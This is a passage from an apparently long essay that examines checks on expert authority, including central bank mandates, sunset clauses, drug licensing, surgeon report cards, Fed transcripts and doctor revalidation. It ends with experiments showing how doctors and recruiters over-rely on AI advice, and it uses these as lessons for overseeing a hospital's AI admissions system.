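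Parliament's examination is the weak part. It doesn't vote on the Treasury's yearly letter, and the government refused to publish drafts of it because doing so might create long periods of uncertainty. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023) found that the Bank's responsibilities had grown but scrutiny of it had not grown to match. The Bank's balance sheet had grown from about 5% of national output to about 50%, largely because it had bought government debt. The committee wanted to keep the Bank independent but have Parliament review its responsibilities and performance every five years.

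The European Central Bank is harder to correct. A treaty makes price stability its main goal and forbids governments to give it instructions, but the bank decides what price stability means. In 2021 it changed its target from just below 2% inflation to 2%, and said it would treat misses in either direction as equally undesirable. The European Parliament questions the bank's president regularly but can't change its mandate, because that would require every member state to ratify a new treaty. New Zealand, by contrast, made employment an equal goal for its central bank in 2019 and reversed the change in 2023 after an election.

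The treaty protects the European Central Bank very well from politicians who want low interest rates before an election, but it would also protect a mandate that turned out to be mistaken. Courts are the main remaining check, and they tend to defer to the bank's economic judgement, though Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2020 that the bank had not properly justified a bond-buying programme.

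### Authority that expires

After J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI for 48 years, Congress limited directors in 1976 to a single ten-year term. Only Robert Mueller has reached the limit. In 2011 President Barack Obama wanted him to stay two more years, and Congress passed a special law to allow it. The Senate had to confirm him again, which it did by 100 votes to none. The limit was therefore easy to relax for a popular director, but politicians had to do so openly and for a fixed period, whereas presidents had kept Hoover by doing nothing.

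The ten-year limit on an FBI director's term guards only against a director staying too long. It does not protect the director from being fired, which a president may do at any time. Bill Clinton fired William Sessions in 1993, and Donald Trump fired James Comey in 2017, less than four years into Comey's term.

Legislators can also add a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless they vote to renew it. In theory, this makes supporters show that the power is still worth having. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, within days of bombings in Birmingham, and Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until permanent legislation replaced it in 2000. Members who voted against renewal risked blame for the next attack, and few voters would have thanked them for ending a power that seemed to work.

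The expiry dates in the American Patriot Act of 2001 had mixed results. Congress set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two let the government demand business records. Congress renewed it several times, although most members knew little about how the government used it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was using it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. A federal oversight board then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

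That evidence was public when the provision next expired, on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress passed a law that ended the bulk collection. An expiry date forces a vote, but legislators can review a power properly only if they know how it has been used.

Texas has tried to make such reviews routine. Most of its state agencies expire about every 12 years unless the legislature renews them, and a commission with its own staff studies each one first. Since 1977 legislators have abolished about 40 agencies and merged others. But in 2019 they failed to agree on a bill about the agency that licensed plumbers, so it was due to close. Builders and plumbers feared chaos, and Governor Greg Abbott kept it open with his emergency powers, citing damage from a hurricane two years earlier. People needed licensed plumbers, and nobody had arranged another way to license them. An expiry date on the hospital's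 admissions system would have failed for the same reason.

### Separating promotion from regulation

When Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, it took safety regulation away from officials whose job was to make nuclear power succeed. Japan took much longer to separate the two roles. Until after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, its nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed the disaster partly on collusion between the government, the regulators and the company that ran the plant.

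Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in 2012, had more freedom than its predecessor to refuse the industry's requests. In November 2024 it formally rejected a reactor's restart application for the first time, because an active fault might run beneath the Tsuruga plant. The refusal shows that the regulator was willing to disappoint the industry, as its predecessor seldom was, though it doesn't prove that Japanese reactors are safer.

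Legally separating regulation from promotion is not enough if the regulator still depends on the company for expertise. The regulator also needs engineers who can find problems and managers who will support them. In 1996 Congress removed most of the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote air travel, but the agency still relied on Boeing's employees to do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional committee found in 2020 that the agency's managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

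### Asking the person affected

Informed consent limits a doctor's authority to the treatment the patient has agreed to. The phrase entered American law in 1957, in the case of Martin Salgo, whose legs were paralysed after doctors injected dye to X-ray his main artery. A California court held that doctors must disclose the facts a patient needs for "intelligent consent", but left them some discretion over how much to say about risks.

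For decades courts disagreed about who should decide what a patient needed to know. British courts largely left this to doctors, and a doctor who didn't disclose a risk was usually not liable if responsible colleagues would have done the same. The Supreme Court replaced that standard in 2015, in Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor did not tell her, believing that most women who knew would ask for a caesarean and that this was not in their interests. The baby did get stuck and was left severely disabled.

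The court ruled that a doctor must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, and any risk that the doctor should know this patient would think significant. The rule resembles Raz's exception for choices people should make for themselves. Montgomery had to live with the result of the birth, although the doctor may well have known more about births.

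Consent requires understanding as well as a signature. *Quality of informed consent in cancer clinical trials* (Joffe and colleagues, 2001) surveyed about 200 people who had agreed to join trials. Around 90% were satisfied with how doctors had obtained their consent, but 70% did not recognise that the treatment was unproven. Clear information can change what patients choose. Stacey and colleagues (2017) reviewed 105 randomised studies of decision aids, such as leaflets and videos that set out the options and their likely results. Patients who used the aids scored about 13 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests and were about 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery.

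Consent works only for decisions that one person can refuse without deciding for everyone else, such as whether to have an operation. It doesn't work for setting a national interest rate, because one borrower's refusal would block the rate for everyone.

### Permission before use

After the Tuskegee study became public, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974. Federally funded researchers now need approval from an ethics board before they start work on human subjects. A board must have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. The board weighs the risks and checks how researchers will obtain consent. It can refuse permission or stop a study, so the decision belongs to people who would not get credit for the discovery.

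Some boards have approved research they should have stopped. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, invented a medical gel and a plan to pour it into patients' abdomens after surgery. Two private boards rejected the plan as too dangerous, but a third, Coast IRB, approved it unanimously. Companies pay private boards and can choose among them, so a lenient board may attract more business. It is hard to know how much harm boards prevent, because nobody knows what would have happened in the studies they refused or changed. In 2023 the office recommended that the government look for ways to measure whether boards protect people.

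The evidence is better for drugs. Before 1962, American companies had to show only that a new drug was safe, and they could start selling it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a fixed period. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly asking for more data. In other countries, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress responded with a law that requires companies to prove that a drug works and to wait for the FDA's approval, so a new drug now stays off the market if the FDA does nothing. Requiring proof that a drug works would not have stopped thalidomide, which did help people sleep, but that requirement had a large effect of its own.

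The FDA had to apply the new standard to drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. Panels of outside experts reviewed the evidence for more than 3,000 products. By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of them effective and 1,051 ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of the ineffective ones for years. As with lobotomy, they saw patients get better but had no comparison group.

Licensing fails when the regulator accepts a weak substitute for the result patients want. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, mainly because it reduced a protein in the brain. The agency's outside advisers had found almost unanimously that the evidence did not show a benefit to patients. Few patients took it, and in 2024 its maker announced that it would stop selling the drug.

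### What the limits cost

Critics of drug licensing argue that delays in approving drugs also kill people. Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that about 42 new drugs a year reached Americans before the 1962 law, and about 16 a year after it. He concluded that patients had lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones.

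The law was probably responsible for only part of that fall. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require companies to prove that drugs worked. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, so something besides the American law was making discovery harder. The count of new drugs also includes useless ones, and the FDA's review suggests that many older drugs were useless, so part of the fall may not have been a loss.

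Even so, some delays did harm patients. In the 1970s British doctors could prescribe several heart drugs called beta blockers years before American doctors could, and critics estimated that thousands of Americans died because of the wait. But the delay also protected Americans from one of those drugs, practolol, which its maker withdrew from general use after it turned out to damage some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens.

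Regulators have an incentive to act too slowly. The victims of a bad drug can be identified and their families can complain to Congress, while people who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that it would have saved them. Ethics rules can also delay useful work. Hospitals in Michigan cut bloodstream infections in intensive care by up to two thirds with a short checklist of precautions, such as washing hands. In 2007 federal officials objected that the project counted as research and had not gone through proper ethics review, and its organisers stopped collecting data. After public criticism, the officials let the work continue in early 2008.

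Some of this harm comes from understaffing. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and set target dates for its decisions. Approval times roughly halved over the following decade, while companies still had to prove that their drugs worked. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their most pessimistic estimate for drugs later withdrawn as unsafe was about 56,000 years of life lost.

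The target dates may have done some harm. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data, and withdrawals for safety reasons are so rare that the size of the effect is uncertain. If the finding is right, pressure to finish on time made the reviews worse, even though extra reviewers had made them faster.

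## Checks on whether experts' results were real

A drug regulator has to decide whether to approve a drug using the evidence available before most patients take it. Similarly, a legislature that gives a central bank control of interest rates can't yet know how well the bank will set them. Someone therefore has to keep checking the results afterwards. Researchers have studied several ways of doing this for doctors and central bankers, and some worked far better than others.

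### Heart drugs that worked on the monitor

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the wrong part of the heart. These people are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors often gave them drugs to suppress the extra beats (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*). Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats very well, and doctors could see this on a heart monitor. But nobody had shown that patients who took them lived longer.

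Researchers ran the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to settle this. Twenty-seven medical centres began assigning patients in June 1987, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed, which was how doctors normally judged whether the treatment worked. They then randomly gave each of these patients either the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

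The organisers stopped both drugs in April 1989 because too many of the patients taking them were dying. Of the 755 patients on a drug, 432 took encainide and 323 took flecainide. The final count covers an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
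| Total | 63 | 26 |

Journal Watch (1991) called the difference in total deaths highly significant. Of the patients on the drugs, 8.3% died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The trial continued testing a third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when that part was also stopped early because of excess deaths.

Individual doctors had little chance of noticing that the drugs increased deaths. After one year, 90% of patients on the drugs were alive, against 95% on placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). A doctor with 20 such patients would expect two deaths a year if all of them took the drugs and one if none did. By chance, about four in ten doctors with all 20 patients on the drugs would see no more than one death. Even two deaths would not look strange among people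 who had recently had heart attacks. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and further heart attacks were equally common in both groups, so doctors got no warning from them either.

Extra heartbeats predicted death, and the drugs removed them, but doctors wrongly assumed that removing this warning sign would also remove the danger. More experience with the drugs strengthened this belief, because patients' monitor readings kept improving. The trial revealed the mistake because it counted deaths and compared treated patients with similar patients who did not take the drugs. Its result applies to people with mild or no symptoms after a heart attack, and doctors still use flecainide for some other patients.

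### Publishing surgeons' death rates

Surgeons are harder to test in a trial than drugs, because few patients would let a researcher choose their surgeon at random. New York State's health department took a different approach around 1990, when it began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery, first for hospitals and then for individual surgeons. The parents at Bristol had no such figures when they agreed to their children's operations.

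Raw death rates would be unfair to surgeons who take the sickest patients, so the state adjusts them. Suppose 8 of a surgeon's 200 patients die, a rate of 4%, when the state average is 3%. If a statistical model using the patients' ages, heart function and other illnesses predicts 10 deaths, the surgeon has had 80% of the expected number. The published rate is then 80% of the state average, or 2.4%, which is below average even though the raw rate was above it.

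After publication began, deaths from bypass surgery among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationwide, according to a study described in California Healthline's *Cardiac Care*. By 1992 New York had the lowest risk-adjusted rate of any state. The national fall suggests that more than half of New York's improvement would have happened anyway. Fierce Healthcare's *SPOTLIGHT* reports that years later the state's death rate was 1.61%, about half the rate when reporting started, but surgery was improving everywhere over that period.

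Critics argued that surgeons had improved their figures by turning away the sickest patients. This would help a surgeon only if the risk adjustment were imperfect, because a perfect one would raise the expected number of deaths by the right amount for each riskier patient. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of dying and the model estimates 20%. Each such patient adds an average of 0.3 deaths to the surgeon's record but only 0.2 to the expected number. Even a surgeon who only suspects that the model underestimates the risk has a reason to refuse these patients.

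The evidence conflicts on whether the reports led surgeons to refuse high-risk patients. In Pennsylvania, which published similar reports, many heart surgeons told Schneider and Epstein (1996) that they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Omoigui and colleagues (1996) found that the bypass patients who left New York for surgery were more often high-risk after the reports began. But the Medicare study found that the share of New Yorkers who had their bypass in another state fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, and that older heart attack patients in New York became more likely to get the operation.

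Those findings are less contradictory than they look, because the total number of operations can rise while surgeons choose healthier patients. Dranove and colleagues (2003) rightly checked for this by following older heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery, since a death rate among operated patients leaves out anyone surgeons refused. They concluded that the reports had harmed patients overall, because the sickest ones found it harder to get surgery. Their data covered only the first few years, and surgeons may have become less nervous later.

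Surgeons could also improve their scores without treating patients any better. Hospitals supplied the data on how ill their patients were, and Green and Wintfeld (1995) found that the share of patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from about 7% to 17% between 1989 and 1991. New York's patients can't have become that much sicker in two years. Some hospitals had probably missed the disease before, and others may have begun to record it too readily.

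The reports affected surgeons, though perhaps not as the state intended. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system* found no link between surgeons' results and their later share of patients. But surgeons whose patients had the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report. Researchers disagree about how much patients used the reports to choose a surgeon, but the reports may have influenced surgeons mainly through colleagues, hospital managers and the surgeons' own embarrassment.

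### What central bankers did when they learned of the transcripts

Publishing results pressures experts to do well, or to look good. Publishing the discussion behind a decision could do the same, and an accident at the Federal Reserve let economists measure the effect.

All 19 members of the Fed's interest-rate committee join its debates, but only 12 vote at a time. Staff had recorded the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was putting pressure on the Fed, most members learned that typists had transcribed every tape before it was erased and that the Fed had kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members assumed that it would publish future ones too. Alan Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would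 leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) compares what members said in the four years before and after the discovery. The researchers counted words, questions and numbers. They also used a program to group words that tend to occur together, such as those about jobs or inflation, into 40 topics, then measured how many topics each member raised and how closely each one followed the rest of the committee.

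Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because the economy also changed during those years and gave members different things to discuss. Both groups faced the same economy, but newcomers had more reputation still to earn, so Holmström's career-concerns model predicts that they should respond more strongly to being watched. If they changed more than the veterans after October 1993, publication was the likely reason.

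Newcomers did change more, and the direction depended on the part of the meeting. Members first presented their views of the economy, which they had spent weeks preparing. The table shows how far newcomers changed relative to colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, as a share of the average before 1993.

| What newcomers did, relative to veterans | Prepared discussion of the economy | Open debate on interest rates |
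|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | +48% | +78% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Separate statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Range of topics | Less like their colleagues' | Narrower, and more like their colleagues' |

Newcomers apparently prepared more and raised new subjects in the first discussion. In the second, which followed Greenspan's own proposal, they read out a few long statements and mostly stayed out of the debate. They also became more likely to use language typical of members who agreed with him, but this effect was small, about 3.5%. Hansen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference when they used another researcher's count of open disagreements, made by reading the transcripts. The evidence that newcomers took less part in the debate is therefore stronger than the evidence that they hid their disagreement.

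To test the method, the economists pretended the discovery had happened in October 1990 and ran the same comparison on the earlier meetings. They found almost no effect, which suggests that newcomers and veterans weren't already drifting apart.

Hansen and colleagues then asked whose topics the other members later took up. After 1993, newcomers had more influence on what their colleagues, especially Greenspan, discussed, so the economists think the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. That is reasonable, but influence on a conversation doesn't prove that the committee set better interest rates. Members may also have quoted more numbers to impress future readers. A published record of experts' discussions will probably contain more evidence and less doubt than the experts would have expressed in private.

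### Bernanke at the Bank of England

British inflation peaked in late 2022 at more than eight percentage points above what the Bank of England had forecast in mid-2021. In July 2023 the Bank's board, the Court of Directors, asked Ben Bernanke, a Nobel laureate and former Fed chair, to review its forecasting. With help from the Bank's internal evaluation office, he held about 60 interviews, spent three weeks at the Bank and sat in on the meetings where its committee set interest rates.

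*Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had those of six other central banks and of outside forecasters in Britain. Bernanke thought unusually large errors were probably inevitable after a pandemic and a war. Comparing the Bank with other forecasters protects it from unfair blame, but is less useful for finding mistakes that all central bankers make. Bernanke acknowledged that any faults in method seemed common to the whole profession.

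He criticised the Bank's tools most sharply. Some important software was out of date, and the main economic model, COMPASS, had significant shortcomings. Staff had patched the system so often that they struggled to run alternative scenarios or learn from past errors. They built each forecast by making small changes to the last one, and used their own judgement to cover problems in the models. This could make them slow to notice that the economy had changed. Their corrections could also hide that a model was getting worse, much as Azevedo describes in AI systems.

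Bernanke made 12 recommendations, and the Bank promised to act on all of them. Some economists wanted more. Robert Wood, of the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics, called Bernanke's review "a huge missed opportunity" in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses edited by Aikman and Barwell.

In January 2026 the Bank published its first *Forecast Evaluation Report*, in which staff examined their own errors and released the computer code they had used. They found that none of the alternatives they tested would have beaten the Bank's forecasts over the past decade. Energy prices explained about half of the largest inflation error, and other global factors explained most of the rest. But staff admitted that they had predicted too much unemployment since 2015, and that after 2022 they had repeatedly expected inflation to fall faster than it did. Bernanke had wanted the Bank to replace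 or thoroughly rebuild COMPASS. Staff have improved how it handles energy, but it is still central to the forecast.

The forecast used to represent the committee's best collective judgement, but now a majority need only agree that it is a reasonable baseline. In April 2026, when war in the Middle East made energy prices hard to predict, the Bank of England published three scenarios and no central forecast. By November, its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) again included a central projection, along with two scenarios and some illustrative rules for interest rates.

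Scenarios convey uncertainty more honestly, but they make the Bank harder to check. Without stated probabilities, three scenarios are harder for outsiders to score against what happened than a single forecast is. Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, argued for keeping the central forecast in a speech that June. Taylor (2026), in *Central reservations*, also showed that the forecasts made in 2025 had erred in one direction, overestimating inflation. He partly blamed the Bank's habit of assuming that interest rates will follow the path financial markets imply. Bernanke had warned about that assumption, but left the boldest remedy, publishing the committee's own expected path, for the Bank to consider later.

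### Re-licensing every doctor

Since December 2012, British doctors have had to show regularly that they are fit to practise. Each doctor collects evidence about their work, such as feedback from patients and colleagues, and discusses it at a yearly appraisal. About every five years, the responsible officer, a senior doctor at their organisation, makes a recommendation to the General Medical Council (GMC). A doctor who fails to satisfy the GMC can lose their licence to practise.

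*Evaluating the development of medical revalidation in England* (Archer, Bloor and colleagues, 2018), which the government funded, examined deaths, readmissions and similar measures for six common conditions and operations in English hospitals between 2008 and 2015. Because doctors faced re-licensing on different dates, the researchers could look for a change around each doctor's date and separate it from general improvements in care. Death rates fell for all six, but re-licensing made no detectable difference, even among doctors whose earlier results had been poor.

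This doesn't prove that re-licensing was useless, because a scheme could make some doctors noticeably better and still barely change such figures. With one exception, doctors and hospitals together explained no more than 11% of the variation in patients' results. The rest came from chance and from differences between patients that the data didn't capture. Most doctors also treated too few similar patients for anyone to judge them reliably. Managers did report dealing with some worrying doctors more effectively, though they ran the system themselves.

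Archer and colleagues found a clearer effect on whether doctors stayed in the job. Among 19,334 hospital consultants, the rate of stopping clinical work was 2.3 times as high while they awaited their first recommendation as before the scheme applied to them. New York's reports had mostly driven out surgeons with bad results. In England, after correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no reliable difference in death rates between the patients of doctors who left and those of doctors who stayed. Good doctors who disliked the paperwork may have left along with bad ones who feared exposure.

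In a 2016 survey of doctors, 42% said they had changed their practice after their latest appraisal, according to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, but fewer than half thought appraisal was an effective way to improve care. More than 26,000 doctors answered, only 16% of those asked, according to MDDUS's *Revalidation “starting to have an impact” says GMC* (2016). A final report that the regulator paid for, summarised in the GMC's *Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation*, found no statistical evidence that employers were catching problems earlier.

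Oversight was weakest for temporary doctors and those in private practice, who move between employers that often don't share information. Archer and colleagues feared that stricter hospitals might push some doctors towards places where fewer people watched them. The researchers could not show that the scheme was worth its cost.

### What made a check work

These checks differ in who controls the evidence, how independent the judge is, how easily people can distort the measure, and what happens after a bad result.

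| Check | Who holds the data | Who judges | Can people game it? | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia trial | The trial's researchers | Researchers comparing random groups | Hardly, because it counts deaths | The trial stops the drug |
| Surgeon reports | The state, from hospital records | The state health department | Yes, by refusing or relabelling patients | Publicity; some surgeons leave |
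| Fed transcripts | The Fed, then everyone after five years | Any reader | Yes, by scripting remarks | Damage to reputation |
| Bernanke review | Mostly the Bank | An outsider the Bank chose | Partly, since the Bank chooses what to forecast | The Bank promises changes |
| Doctors' re-licensing | Mostly employers | A senior doctor, then the GMC | Yes, by choosing flattering evidence | Delay, or loss of the licence |

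The scheme with the most severe penalty, loss of a doctor's licence, has the least measurable effect on patients. A penalty is of little use if the evidence can't distinguish a bad doctor from an unlucky one. The GMC can take the licence away, but it receives almost nothing beyond the recommendation, while the employer keeps the details.

Some checks are also more independent than others. Bernanke did not work for the Bank, but the Bank chose him, much as AI companies choose many of their outside assessors. It asked him about forecasting, not about whether the committee should have raised interest rates sooner. New York's health department could publish without surgeons' permission, but it relied on hospitals to describe their patients, so it needed audits as well as legal power.

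The more a number matters to the person it measures, the more reason that person has to distort it. New York's surgeons faced this temptation, but the heart trial judged a treatment and threatened no doctor's career. An institution can reduce the problem by judging a practice before it judges the people who follow it, and by counting the people the expert turned away. For the hospital's admissions system, that would mean finding out what happened to all the old people it sent home, including those who never came back.

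The heart trial also needed patients who went without the drug. A hospital could similarly let doctors decide a random sample of admissions without the AI and compare the results with those of other admissions, as long as enough doctors still knew how to make these decisions.

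## Experiments on human overseers and on AI models

Having doctors review the hospital's admissions system would help patients only if the doctors noticed the system's mistakes. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that a sensible overseer checks less as an agent improves, but it can't show how well real people check. Experimenters can measure this by giving people deliberately wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. Other researchers test whether AI models misbehave when they have the chance.

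### The operator who only watches

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Engineers automated these plants partly because they thought human operators were unreliable, but they still left the operators the work nobody knew how to automate. That usually meant watching the computer and taking over when something went wrong.

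Automating a plant makes it harder for a human operator to take over the controls. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who has only watched for years may work like a beginner. He has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get that feel.

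Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Earlier experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators are also expected to judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

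Bainbridge also worried that the former manual operators who ran the first automated plants relied on skills their successors would never learn. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to step in. The hospital did the opposite when it let its bed managers retire without training anyone to replace them.

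Her paper draws on other people's studies for its argument and includes a counterexample. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process back to manual.

### Recruiters with a better AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people pay less attention when their AI is better. His reasoning resembles Aghion and Tirole's. Suppose a recruiter can always find the right answer by checking a job application, but the effort offsets a tenth of the benefit of being right. If the AI's recommendation has a 75% chance of being right, she should check, and her decision will be right. If it has a 95% chance, she should accept it, and she will be wrong one time in twenty. A better AI can therefore lead to worse decisions, even though the recruiter is better off.

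Before chatbots came into wide use, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge 44 applications for a job that needed good mathematics. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was always right. He told those with an AI how accurate it was and let them practise with it. The table covers the last 32 applications and adjusts for differences between recruiters.

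| AI the recruiter had | Seconds per application | Correct decisions | Score out of 10, counting confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 30 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 19 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Always right | 19 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 50% longer on each application than those with the 85% AI or no AI. The weaker AI therefore seems to have made people more careful, rather than the better one making them careless. The two groups with AI made almost the same share of correct decisions. The group with the weaker AI did better only on the score that counted confidence, and that difference was of borderline statistical significance.

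Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% AI would have done much better alone. For every 100 applications, the recruiters who used it rejected about 11 more right recommendations than wrong ones. Even recruiters whose AI was always right overruled it about 15% of the time. Collins also notes that Dell'Acqua described the two imperfect AIs differently, for example saying that one had made "a few" mistakes and the other "some", which may have affected how hard people worked. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more confident about the difference in time.

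The experiment therefore somewhat supports the prediction that people work less hard with a better AI, but the recruiters did not obey the better AI blindly. They overruled it too often, and they didn't check carefully enough to improve on it.

### Doctors given wrong advice

More recent trials have tested doctors who had access to chatbot advice. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to judge its output critically. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the patients.

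*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that roughly 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT.

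The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better with no AI. Part of the gap may exist because right advice helped the other group. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below baseline.

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a short track record to rely on, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results.

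| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of their ratings wrong. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much of their trust in the AI came from its track record and how much they would have given any AI.

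References can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources. They judged whether each source supported that answer before giving their final one. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

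In 48 cases the doctor started with the right answer and the AI had a wrong one. The doctor kept her answer in 23 of the 25 cases where she thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where she thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random, so wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible in other ways. But even though the doctors had written down their own answers first and had looked at the evidence, they gave up a right answer in most cases where the sources seemed to support a wrong one.

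Other doctors resisted bad advice better. In a study of skin diseases described in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, wrong AI explanations often misled people without medical training but did not mislead primary care doctors. When the AI was wrong, untrained people's accuracy fell by 14.6% if they saw only its answer and by 21.1% if they also saw a written explanation, according to DHInsights. The two groups are hard to compare because the untrained people had an easier task, deciding whether a mole was cancerous. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that medical students deferred to wrong advice more than doctors did on the same task.

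*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also found that misleading explanations reduced accuracy among 111 medical students, while correct explanations gave no significant benefit. This matters for the hospital because its junior doctors, who trained alongside the admissions system, are the most likely to follow its mistakes. Within a few years they will be the senior doctors responsible for catching them.

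### When people stop using an algorithm

Older research seems to contradict the fear that people trust machines too much. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) suggests that people may start out expecting too much of an algorithm and doubt that it can learn from its mistakes.

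Later experiments, however, found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. This matters because an AI system could hardly gain unchecked authority if people always stopped trusting it after its first few mistakes. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies in *AI aversion or appreciation?* to try to explain the conflicting results. They found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the decision doesn't need to be tailored to an individual. Otherwise they tend to prefer a person. As AI improves, people will probably consider it more capable than humans for more decisions.

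People also have to see a system's mistakes before the mistakes can put them off using it. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments saw how the model's forecasts had turned out, whereas the doctors in the faulty-advice trials had to discover the errors themselves. The hospital never found out what happened to many of the old people it sent home, so its staff had no reason to become averse to the system.

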